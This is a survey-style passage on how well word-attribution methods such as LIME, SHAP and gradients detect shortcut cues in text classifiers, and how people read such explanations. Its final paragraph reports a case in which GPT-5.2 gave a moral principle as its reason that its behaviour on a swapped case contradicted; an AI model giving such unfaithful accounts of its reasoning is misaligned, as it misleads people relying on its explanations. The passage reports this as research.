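A model may ignore a cue even when the cue predicts the label perfectly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier image dataset in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators had assumed that a correct explanation must highlight the background, but a model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone. To force a model to use the cue, Zhou and colleagues kept each label in a two-class dataset with probability $r$, flipped it otherwise, and then added a cue that matched the resulting label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$, any accuracy above 50% must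 come from the cue or from luck, and luck becomes negligible on a large test set.

They trained 100 image classifiers this way, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. A perfect explanation of those models would give all the credit to the altered part of the image. SHAP came closest of the five methods, giving that part an average of 69% of the credit when it covered 40% of the image.

For a single planted word, the local and global questions have the same answer, because the word decides the label wherever it appears. A method that highlights it has therefore found a word with a large influence per occurrence. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because if a method misses a word strong enough to override the rest of the review, there is little reason to trust its other highlights as a guide to what the model relies on.

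### The best method changes with the cue

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses three kinds of cue. The simplest is a single token. In the second, "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both "#0" and "#1" are present and the label depends on which comes first. For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone does not predict the label. Film reviews contain a similar natural cue, since "3 out of 10" reveals the verdict but "3" alone does not.

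They tested short film reviews, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. These are the precision scores for IMDB, using one of the better settings for each method:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
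| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For the LSTM, all four methods are perfect when the cue is a single token, but their precision ranges from 0.35 to 0.71 when the cue is a token in context. Testing only the first case would therefore overstate their reliability. The gradient norm is the best method for BERT on both two-token cues, but it finds only about half of the cue tokens for the LSTM. In the toxicity comments, a reader would have to check an average of 26 words in the LSTM's ranking to find both tokens of the context cue, compared with two for BERT.

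The settings matter as much as the choice of method. Reducing BERT's gradients to one score per word by taking their mean instead of their length lowers precision for a single token in IMDB reviews from 0.99 to about 0.40. The precision of Integrated Gradients falls from 0.99 to 0.28 when the baseline uses BERT's padding symbol instead of its mask symbol. LIME's precision on the ordered pair rises from 0.44 with 100 altered copies of the text to 0.70 with 1,000, and hardly improves after that. Deleting words, as LIME for text does by default, gave worse results on average than replacing them with a symbol for unknown words.

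The researchers recommend the gradient norm for finding simple word cues in BERT. That advice is sound within the limits of the experiment, which used one training run per model and did not include SHAP. The norm also can't show which label "#1" favours. The models are also old. For newer ones too, a method's success with one model and one kind of cue is weak evidence that it will work with others.

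### Recovering a rule from many explanations

When an explanation finds a cue in one text, the reader must still work out that the cue reflects a general rule. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, tried to recover such rules automatically. They trained BERT on short film reviews with two planted rules. Reviews containing the invented word COMMON together with CLASS_0 were labelled negative, and those containing COMMON together with CLASS_1 were labelled positive. Each of the three words also appeared alone in other reviews, where it had no effect on the label.

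They then represented each review as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry is the word's gradient-norm score if it is one of the review's five highest-scoring words, and zero otherwise. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the reviews that the model had labelled negative into three groups. One group contained all 227 reviews with a planted pair and no others. Grouping the reviews by words statistically associated with the predicted label did much worse. It put 226 of the 227 into one group, but they made up only 22% of that group.

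Clustering BERT's internal summaries of the reviews also recovered the planted rule perfectly, without any word scores. The two approaches gave different results only on real data. Ebert and colleagues clustered 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT model had labelled negative, 245 of which contained an explicit rating such as "4/10". Clustering by word scores produced a group whose top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in that group, which held half of all the reviews with ratings. When the internal summaries were used instead, only 12% of the reviews in the best group contained a rating. A test with a planted rule can therefore be too easy to distinguish a good tool from a poor one.

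The other half of the ratings are harder to interpret. Most of those reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring words. The gradient norm may have missed the model's reliance on the rating, or the model may have relied on other words in those reviews. Without a planted answer, we can't tell which from the scores alone.

In the Wikipedia toxicity data, the same approach found a cluster of comments that all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a title. Software had generated them, none were toxic, and they made up more than 1% of the test set. Few people would think to look for such a cue in advance.

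Ebert and colleagues also tested directly whether words with high average scores affect the model in other texts. They took the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic training comments and inserted them one at a time into 10,000 non-toxic comments. For comparison, they did the same with ten words chosen for their statistical association with toxicity, and with 13 identity terms such as "gay" from an earlier study. They then masked the same words in comments that were toxic:

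| Source of the words | Rise in probability of "toxic" after insertion | Fall after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average scores | 41 points | 34 points |
| Association with the label | 31 points | 22 points |
| Identity terms | 6 points | 12 points |

This is some of the better evidence that word scores averaged over a corpus identify words with global influence, because insertion and masking are different changes but give the same order. However, toxicity is a favourable case. A single insult can make a whole comment toxic, so context matters less than in a film review.

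### Highlights when there is nothing to find

*Explanation Bias is a Product*, from December 2025, tests explanation methods on data with no planted cues. Its three datasets consist of meaningless texts about 20 tokens long with random labels. One uses only "table", "the" and full stops, another uses only full stops and commas, and the third puts a set of different punctuation marks in random order. No word or position predicts the label, and the trained models performed at chance. If a method still often gives its top score to the first token, or to a full stop, the cause is something other than a real signal in the data.

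The researchers recorded the top token in each text for six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and trained each model ten times with different random seeds. They used three measures, each built on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $P_a^{(s)}$ be the distribution of method $a$'s top tokens over positions, or over words, in training run $s$. Let $P_a$ be the same distribution with all ten runs combined, and $U$ an even distribution. Then

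$$\text{Bias-cons}_a=\operatorname*{mean}_{s<s'}\,\text{JS}\bigl(P_a^{(s)},P_a^{(s')}\bigr),\qquad \text{Bias-agg}_a=\text{JS}(P_a,U),\qquad \text{Bias-attr}_a=\operatorname*{mean}_{a'\ne a}\,\text{JS}(P_a,P_{a'})$$

Bias-cons measures how much a method's preferences change when someone retrains the model. Bias-agg measures how far the method is from having no preferences, and Bias-attr measures how far its preferences are from those of the other methods.

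Preferences did appear, and they were too large to be chance. The plain gradient had the strongest preference for certain positions in most cases. With ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, its Bias-agg for position reached 0.66 on the texts of full stops and commas, against 0.07 for LIME. Averaged over the six methods, Bias-agg was:

| Texts made of | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
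|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The researchers describe a trade-off in which the model with less position bias has more word bias. They compared only two models, so this could as easily be a difference between BERT and ModernBERT as a rule that holds for other models.

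A model trained on random labels might still respond more to the first token than to the others, in which case highlighting that token would be faithful. But the six methods showed different biases when explaining the same models, so the models can't account for all of the bias. The plain gradient's poor result here is also compatible with the gradient norm's success at finding planted cues in BERT, because a method can reliably highlight a strong signal and still show its own bias when there is none. Readers can't tell from the highlighting alone which has happened.

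For a global ranking, position bias is a smaller problem than a preference for particular words. If a word occurs in many positions, averaging its scores over a corpus should remove much of the position bias, but not a preference for the word itself.

The researchers also checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual deletion measures, could detect the bias. On the texts of punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient. The models' outputs hardly depended on the input, so removing tokens barely changed them. The scores therefore can't be interpreted in the usual way, as excellent sufficiency and very poor comprehensiveness.

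In a final experiment with real sentences and a real signal, the models had to detect statements about causes. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same class, and each set of three appeared in every possible order. Both models solved the task almost perfectly, but BERT's highlights still fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements, which had no word like "because" to highlight.

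### Rarer and more ordinary cues

One objection to planted tokens like "#0" is that they are much simpler than natural shortcuts. They are new to the model, always indicate the right label, and occur in a sixth of the training examples. Real cues are ordinary words that occur rarely and indicate the right label only some of the time.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue. They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified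 every review that contained the wrong actor. At a frequency of 0.1%, even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores of a planted name with those of a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. Their own method, which traces the output of influential attention heads back to words, separated them about as well as LIME and left a wider gap between the scores. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME used 3,000. LIME can therefore respond to a rare and ordinary-looking cue, but this test is easier than ranking the name first among all the words of a review, because the researchers already knew which word to examine.

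If a name appears in 0.3% of reviews, a prevalence-weighted filter with a threshold of 0.01 would hide it from every explanation, as with "refund" in the earlier example. Reading 100 unfiltered explanations at random would probably miss it too, because the chance that at least one includes the name is only 26%.

Very common words can become cues too. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Before training, the words the model represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "fooled". The researchers gave the old and new sets of similar words to a reference model and measured how much its predictions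 differed between them. The score was 67.4 for "movie" but 0.03 for "film", which they had not turned into a cue. This method needs no word scores, but in this experiment it needed a reference model trained on unbiased reviews.

Even when a method highlights the cue, a reader can overlook it if it is a word they expect to see, such as "movie" in a film review. A highlighted "#1" is easier to catch because it looks suspicious.

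### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used image models to study what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. In one task, models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers added a hospital tag to all training images of children before puberty. A model counted as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the pre-puberty class, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

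When the image contained the tag, explanations of the models that relied on it were fairly similar to an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag. The four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. But explanations of the normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user who checks for a suspected cue can find it highlighted in a model that doesn't use it. When the image contained no tag, the explanation could not highlight one. Likewise, no method can highlight a word that isn't in the review.

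Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a model that relied on a planted signal, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw feature attributions. The median with attributions was still 3 when people were warned about possible spurious signals. The only group with a median on the negative side of the scale had received this warning and saw a different type of explanation, which scores concepts that the user names in advance. The attributions made people more hesitant, which has some value, but did not lead them to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task.

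For text, one response is to have software search for suspicious words. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) first rank words by their average attention scores over a corpus, with a penalty for rare words. They then run the same model on a second collection of texts and keep the words that rank much higher in the first. This removes genuine sentiment words such as "great", which matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, and keeps words such as "Spielberg", which matters only for films. But it also keeps words like "delicious" that are genuine sentiment words in only one field, so they finally replace each remaining word with synonyms. If accuracy changes a good deal, the model probably depended on the particular word and not on its meaning.

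Human annotators judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The share that they confirmed as shortcuts rose with each step:

| Reviews | Attention ranking | After comparing collections | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators could tell that "utensils" and "Pyrex" don't express an opinion, but not whether the model relied on them. When Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts in the kitchen reviews that contained them, accuracy went from 99.15% to 99.21%, which suggests that the model hardly relied on them. Their test with a known answer is more convincing. It used biographies that other researchers had skewed so that gender predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Six of the top ten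 words were on a list of 12 gendered words drawn up in advance, and nine of the 12 were in the top 50.

The second step discards words that matter across datasets and keeps those that matter in only one, because shortcuts tend to be specific to one dataset. A global filter, which measures influence over a broad mixture of reviews, does almost the opposite and might well hide "Spielberg" from someone trying to find out whether the model relies on it. The second step requires several datasets for the same task, which can be expensive to collect, as Chew and colleagues point out.

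*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) goes further and tests whether the classifier depends on each suspected shortcut. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that is true or false for any text. The method then runs statistical tests on two separate parts of the data and keeps the patterns associated with a label. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability changes. Of 100 accepted rewrites checked, 94 kept the correct label.

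On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, 625 proposals led to ten patterns. Tests confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. A pattern's association with the label poorly predicted whether a model used it. Three patterns that BERT relied on had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models learned from the same data. The tests did not confirm that either model used the pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its average effect was 7.4 points, nearly as large as that of negation, which was confirmed, but it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm it.

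The pipeline found no shortcuts in film reviews. Its ten candidates for IMDB were groups of opinion words such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible", and rewriting the reviews without them changed BERT's output by less than one point on average. Because the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, they replaced "terrible" with some other criticism, so the result shows only that BERT doesn't need that particular word, not that BERT ignores it. Deleting the word without replacing it could have a much larger effect. The result also doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because none of the ten candidates was the numerical rating that Ebert and colleagues found in the same dataset.

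*UNMASK* partly answers the objection that planted cues are unrealistic. Negation in the second sentence is a natural shortcut made of ordinary words, and both BERT and RoBERTa depend on it. Researchers could use it to check LIME or SHAP, just as they use "#0". Ravuru and Srivastava did not, because their method uses no word scores. The same list also shows the limits of any test built on words. Of the four patterns with the largest effects on BERT, between 11 and 15 points, three concern how many words the two sentences share and one concerns their relative length. A highlighted word can't express overlap or relative length, however faithful the method that chose it.

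## How far one explanation generalises, and what readers conclude from it

A word-level explanation can be accurate for one review and still mislead readers about others. *ExSum* illustrates this with a film review that calls a script "still memorable for some great one-liners" despite a shaky plot. A RoBERTa model correctly labels the review positive. SHAP gives "memorable" a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" −0.02 and "shaky" −0.39. These scores look sensible, and a reader could easily conclude that, in general, very positive words get high scores and the model ignores stop words such as "for".

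### Turning a generalisation into a rule

ExSum makes such conclusions testable by writing them as rules. Let $u$ be one occurrence of a word and $e(u)$ its score. A rule states which occurrences it applies to, with $a(u)=1$ if it applies and 0 if not, and predicts a range $b(u)$ for the score. Three measures grade the rule:

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(u)\bigr],\qquad \text{validity}=\Pr\bigl(e(u)\in b(u)\mid a(u)=1\bigr)$$

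$$\text{sharpness}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-P_E(b(u))\mid a(u)=1\bigr]$$

Coverage is the share of words that the rule applies to, and validity is how often its prediction is right. $P_E(b(u))$ is the share of all word scores that fall inside the predicted range, so a rule is sharp if a random word's score would rarely fall inside that range. If we measured only coverage and validity, the rule "every score lies between −1 and 1" would look perfect.

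The rule that words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more covers 1.6% of words. Its sharpness is 99.8%, because hardly any words score that high, but its validity is only 3.1%. To raise validity to 90.4%, the range has to start at −0.01, and the rule then means little more than that very positive words seldom count against a positive label. About 71% of all scores fall in that range, so sharpness drops to 28.6%. The original rule does reflect a real tendency, since very positive words are roughly fifteen times as likely as random ones to score 0.48 or more, but it doesn't reliably predict the score of any given word.

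The conclusion about stop words also fails. Their scores stay within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time. The study counts conjunctions, pronouns and punctuation as stop words, which make up about half of the text. Roughly one word in six is therefore a stop word with a score outside that range, while very positive and very negative words together make up about one in ten. Some of the stop-word scores may reflect SHAP's masking more than the reviews, because the researchers found signs that the model rates ungrammatical sentences more negatively.

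The researchers then spent about three hours writing the best rules they could from 300 sentences. Their nine rules together cover every word, with separate rules for negations, people's names, stop words, and stronger and weaker sentiment words. On 1,910 other sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. Ranges that wide would contain a random word's score about 74% of the time, so the rules improved on chance by about 16 points. The work also corrected an impression from the first few reviews that people's names counted in a film's favour. Across the collection, most of their scores were small and lay on either side of zero.

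Most users look at a handful of explanations and don't write rules. To imitate them, the researchers took 1, 10 or 30 random reviews and predicted that later word scores would fall within the middle 90% of those already seen. For very positive words, this prediction was right 45% of the time after one review, 75% after ten and 82% after thirty. After thirty reviews, though, the range was so wide that a random word's score would have fallen inside it 74% of the time. LIME's rule for picking varied examples usually did slightly worse than random selection.

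### One score for every word

A paraphrase task shows how much a reader can predict from a single score per word. A BERT model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and LIME scores the words. The researchers averaged each word's scores over 500 examples and predicted that later scores would lie in a range around the average. They compared this with eleven handwritten rules that use context, testing both on about 40,000 other examples:

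| Prediction | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range around each word's average | 82.3% | 84.4% | 29.4% |
| Rules that use context | 100% | 90.0% | 29.1% |

One of the context rules covers words that appear in both questions. It predicts that such a word's two scores will differ by at most 0.07 if the model classifies the questions as different, and by at most 0.18 if it classifies them as the same. A list with one number per word can't express this rule, because the prediction depends on the other question and on the model's answer.

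The averages fall short partly because the data is sparse. Their validity was 90.8% on the examples used to calculate them, and many words probably occurred only once or twice in those examples. A larger collection would make the averages more reliable and add missing words to the list, but it would not help with words whose scores depend on context.

A fixed global word list can support the claim that a word often matters, but not a claim about how much it matters in the next text. This is a bigger problem for someone who memorises the list than for the global filter, which keeps the local scores. Even so, the filter could remove stop words from the reviews where they have large scores.

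The ranges describe SHAP and LIME scores, which can vary more than the model's treatment of a word does. If a review contains five words of praise, SHAP divides the credit among them, and each may score less than "memorable" would if it were the only one. A wide range therefore shows that readers can't assume a word's score in one review applies to another, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the word inconsistently.

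### Predicting what the model will do

A reader who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted the labels that neural networks gave to film-review excerpts or census records, first without explanations and then with them. In one version of the test, they studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's labels for new ones. In the other, they saw the model's label for an example and predicted the model's label for an altered copy. The models were wrong on half of the examples, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true labels.

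Without explanations, the students predicted 62.7% of the labels for film reviews correctly. LIME raised this by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points, and Anchors raised it by 1.7 points. Neither gain was statistically significant, although a study with so small a sample could easily miss a moderate benefit. On the census records, which have far fewer features than there are words in a vocabulary, LIME produced a statistically significant gain of 11.3 points.

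An explanation can fail even for a very similar text. In one example, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. LIME had listed all three original words but given each a weight below 0.04, so students had no reason to expect the change from its explanation. Students who had seen explanations from the various methods got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

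The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.78, despite its negligible effect on the accuracy of students' predictions. Across all methods, students who rated an explanation 5 instead of 4 were between 2.9 percentage points less and 5.2 percentage points more likely to predict the model correctly. These results don't rule out a small link between ratings and accuracy, but they don't support using ratings instead of testing predictions.

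*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which crowdworkers saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations. They predicted the classifier's output correctly 68% of the time with LIME, 69% with attention scores and 75% with random explanations. The differences were not significant. In SelfExplain, judges predicted better with explanations, but only three judges took part.

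### Local highlights against global words

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest human test of local against global word information. Its 173 participants worked with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, while the BERT model was 89.8% accurate, so participants had few expectations to rely on. Each person guessed the model's label for a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience it described. They saw the model's output change as they typed. After every two practice reviews with explanations, they completed one test review without any.

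For the global explanations, Arora and colleagues trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The student gives each word one fixed weight, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One group saw words highlighted by these weights. Another group also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. The results for BERT were:

| Explanation during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Test reviews whose label participants changed | Average drop in confidence on test reviews |
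|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

Participants with the word list changed the label of nearly a third of the test reviews, two and a half times the rate without explanations. This difference was clearly significant, while the gain from the student's weights alone was significant only at the 10% level. LIME did not help, although participants paid close attention to it. About 67% of the first words they replaced were among the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most strongly. But editing those words lowered the model's confidence less than editing words highlighted by the student's weights or Integrated Gradients.

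This is good evidence that global word information can teach people something useful about a model. But a global filter might not have the same benefit, because it only removes highlights and doesn't give participants new words to add. The list includes words that aren't in the review, which participants could add, and about 18% of the insertions in the test contained a word from the list.

Even with the list, participants were no better at guessing the model's label, so a reader can learn which words a model relies on without being able to predict its label. Knowing that a word pushes BERT towards "genuine" is enough to make a useful edit, but predicting the label requires weighing that word against the rest of the review.

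### Choosing between two models

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they gave people an easier task: choosing the better of two models. One was the earlier classifier of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, which was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on religious and atheist websites. The other was trained on data without many of the misleading words, and was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the websites. A user who compared only held-out accuracy would therefore choose the first model, which did worse on the websites.

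Crowdworkers saw explanations of both models for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and judged which model would work better in the real world. The test had four versions, with 100 people in each. Most people chose correctly in every version, and they did best with LIME and its rule for picking examples. The experiment had no group without explanations, but it does show that people can spot a bad model when its shortcuts look out of place. In this case, a basic knowledge of religion was enough to see that the word "Posting" is not evidence of atheism.

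In another experiment, crowdworkers improved the worse classifier by marking words for removal from its training data. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each person. Five new people then did the same for each of those classifiers, and a third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Accuracy on the websites rose. When LIME's rule picked the examples, each sequence of three people removed an average of 200 words. Removing a word from the training data affects every prediction, so the participants used local explanations to make a global decision. This worked because they could judge whether a word was relevant to religion without knowing how often the model used it.

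A third experiment measured trust directly. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The loss of trust was justified, but every student saw the same bad model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good one.

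Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, found that people struggle when a model's faults are less obvious. They tested nine methods, including two that chose words or phrases at random, on convolutional networks. The texts were Amazon reviews and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. In one task, people compared explanations from a good model and a worse one and chose the more reasonable model. In another, they saw only the three words or phrases that a method ranked highest and guessed which label the model had predicted. Confident correct answers scored 1, hesitant ones 0.5, and wrong answers lost the same amounts:

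| Method | Better model, Amazon | Better model, abstracts | Predicted label, Amazon | Predicted label, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| LRP (phrases) | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

LRP passes the model's output back through the network's layers, and Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find influential phrases. LIME was the best method for conveying the predicted label, but on Amazon reviews no method was significantly better than random words at showing which model was worse. The worse model's training had been stopped too early, so it probably relied on less informative words rather than absurd ones like "Posting". People also tended to prefer explanations with more highlighted text.

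LIME scored high on conveying the predicted label, which shows that its words fit that label and so make a convincing justification for it. It scored nearly as high when the model was wrong (0.64 on both datasets).

The remaining task tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept a prediction. People saw an uncertain prediction, its probability, and words for and against it, and then guessed the true label without reading the text. With LIME on Amazon reviews, they scored 0.50 when the model was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words instead, they scored 0.53 and −0.43. People seem to have mostly followed the model's prediction, whatever the explanation contained.

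### Why global words can feel more trustworthy

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) studied which explanations people trust. They recruited 42 people online and showed them four explanations of a classifier for IMDB reviews. Two were global explanations, one using words from a logistic regression and the other using rules from a decision tree, with both models trained to imitate the classifier. The other two came from LIME and Anchors.

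| Explanation | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | People who trusted it most (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Global words | 3.04 | 27 |
| Global rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

The researchers attribute the preference to how well the words fit the subject. One participant who chose the decision tree said its words were "really related to the movie". This comment reflects how plausible the words seemed, because participants could not check whether the classifier used them. Each person judged trust on only one review, so a few unusual word lists could have had a large effect.

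Readers in this study may have been right to trust the global words. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word the same weight in every review, and the logistic regression agreed with about 99% of its predictions. The same kind of list for a model that depends heavily on context could look just as convincing but be much less accurate. A global filter would probably also make explanations look better to readers, whether or not they became more faithful, because it would remove odd, rare words and leave familiar ones such as "great".

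Cesarini and colleagues concluded that global explanations are less practical than local ones, but they measured practicality by how quickly participants could classify a review themselves. Anchors did best by that measure. However, someone can use a hint to classify a review quickly without learning anything about the model. The study also measured trust, but not whether participants could predict the classifier's behaviour.

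Readers can find even random highlights convincing. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022), participants mostly agreed that the words highlighted by a simple gradient method justified the model's predictions, but they also often agreed when the highlights were randomised. The researchers suspect that people invent improbable links between the words and the label. If so, agreement with the genuine highlights is weak evidence that participants understood the model.

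### Highlights do not communicate scores exactly

Readers can also misjudge the scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports several experiments in which people rated how important highlighted words were to a model. Word length, sentence length, practice with the task and the other scores in the sentence influenced the ratings. The researchers tested two corrections, which reduced the distortion from word length and repeated exposure.

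Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at adjacent words in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They showed 100 crowdworkers 150 Wikipedia sentences with coloured highlights, and described the model as one that separates facts from non-facts. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours represented random scores for 64 participants and SHAP scores for the other 36.

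Readers' ratings of a word's importance depended on its neighbours' colours as well as its own, although only its own should matter if people read highlights accurately. With random scores, a strongly highlighted "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers treat the two words as a unit. A strongly highlighted neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important by comparison. Neighbours also affected ratings with SHAP scores, but in a different pattern, where the word to the right had the stronger effect within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues present this as proof that such distortions exist, and caution that they may differ with other languages, readers or displays.

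These findings suggest that the global filter could mislead readers. If it removes the highlight from "New" but not from "York", readers may see "York" as less important, although its score hasn't changed. Showing the scores next to the colours might help, but neither study tested a filtered display.

### When the model explains itself

Large language models can explain their answers in sentences, which can state conditions that a list of highlighted words can't. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested in February 2026 whether such explanations help an observer predict the model. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees, moral dilemmas and other cases that call for a yes-or-no decision. An observer saw the model's answer for one case and predicted its answer for a similar case,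 with and without the model's explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the observer's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it achieves 9 of the 30 possible points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to between 3.8 and 10.8 points of accuracy. Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations written by another model that had given the same answer. The advantage was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, but it appeared in every model family.

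This result is more encouraging than those of most studies of word highlights, but the observers were five language models, not people. Hase and Bansal's students reported getting tired and forgetting earlier examples, which language models don't do. The cases were also easier to compare than film reviews, because they came from tables of data and differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues' main results don't include LIME or SHAP, so they don't show whether sentences are better than highlights for the same predictions.

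Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women and changed nothing else, it chose to swerve, although the stated principle, read as a general rule, would have ruled that out.
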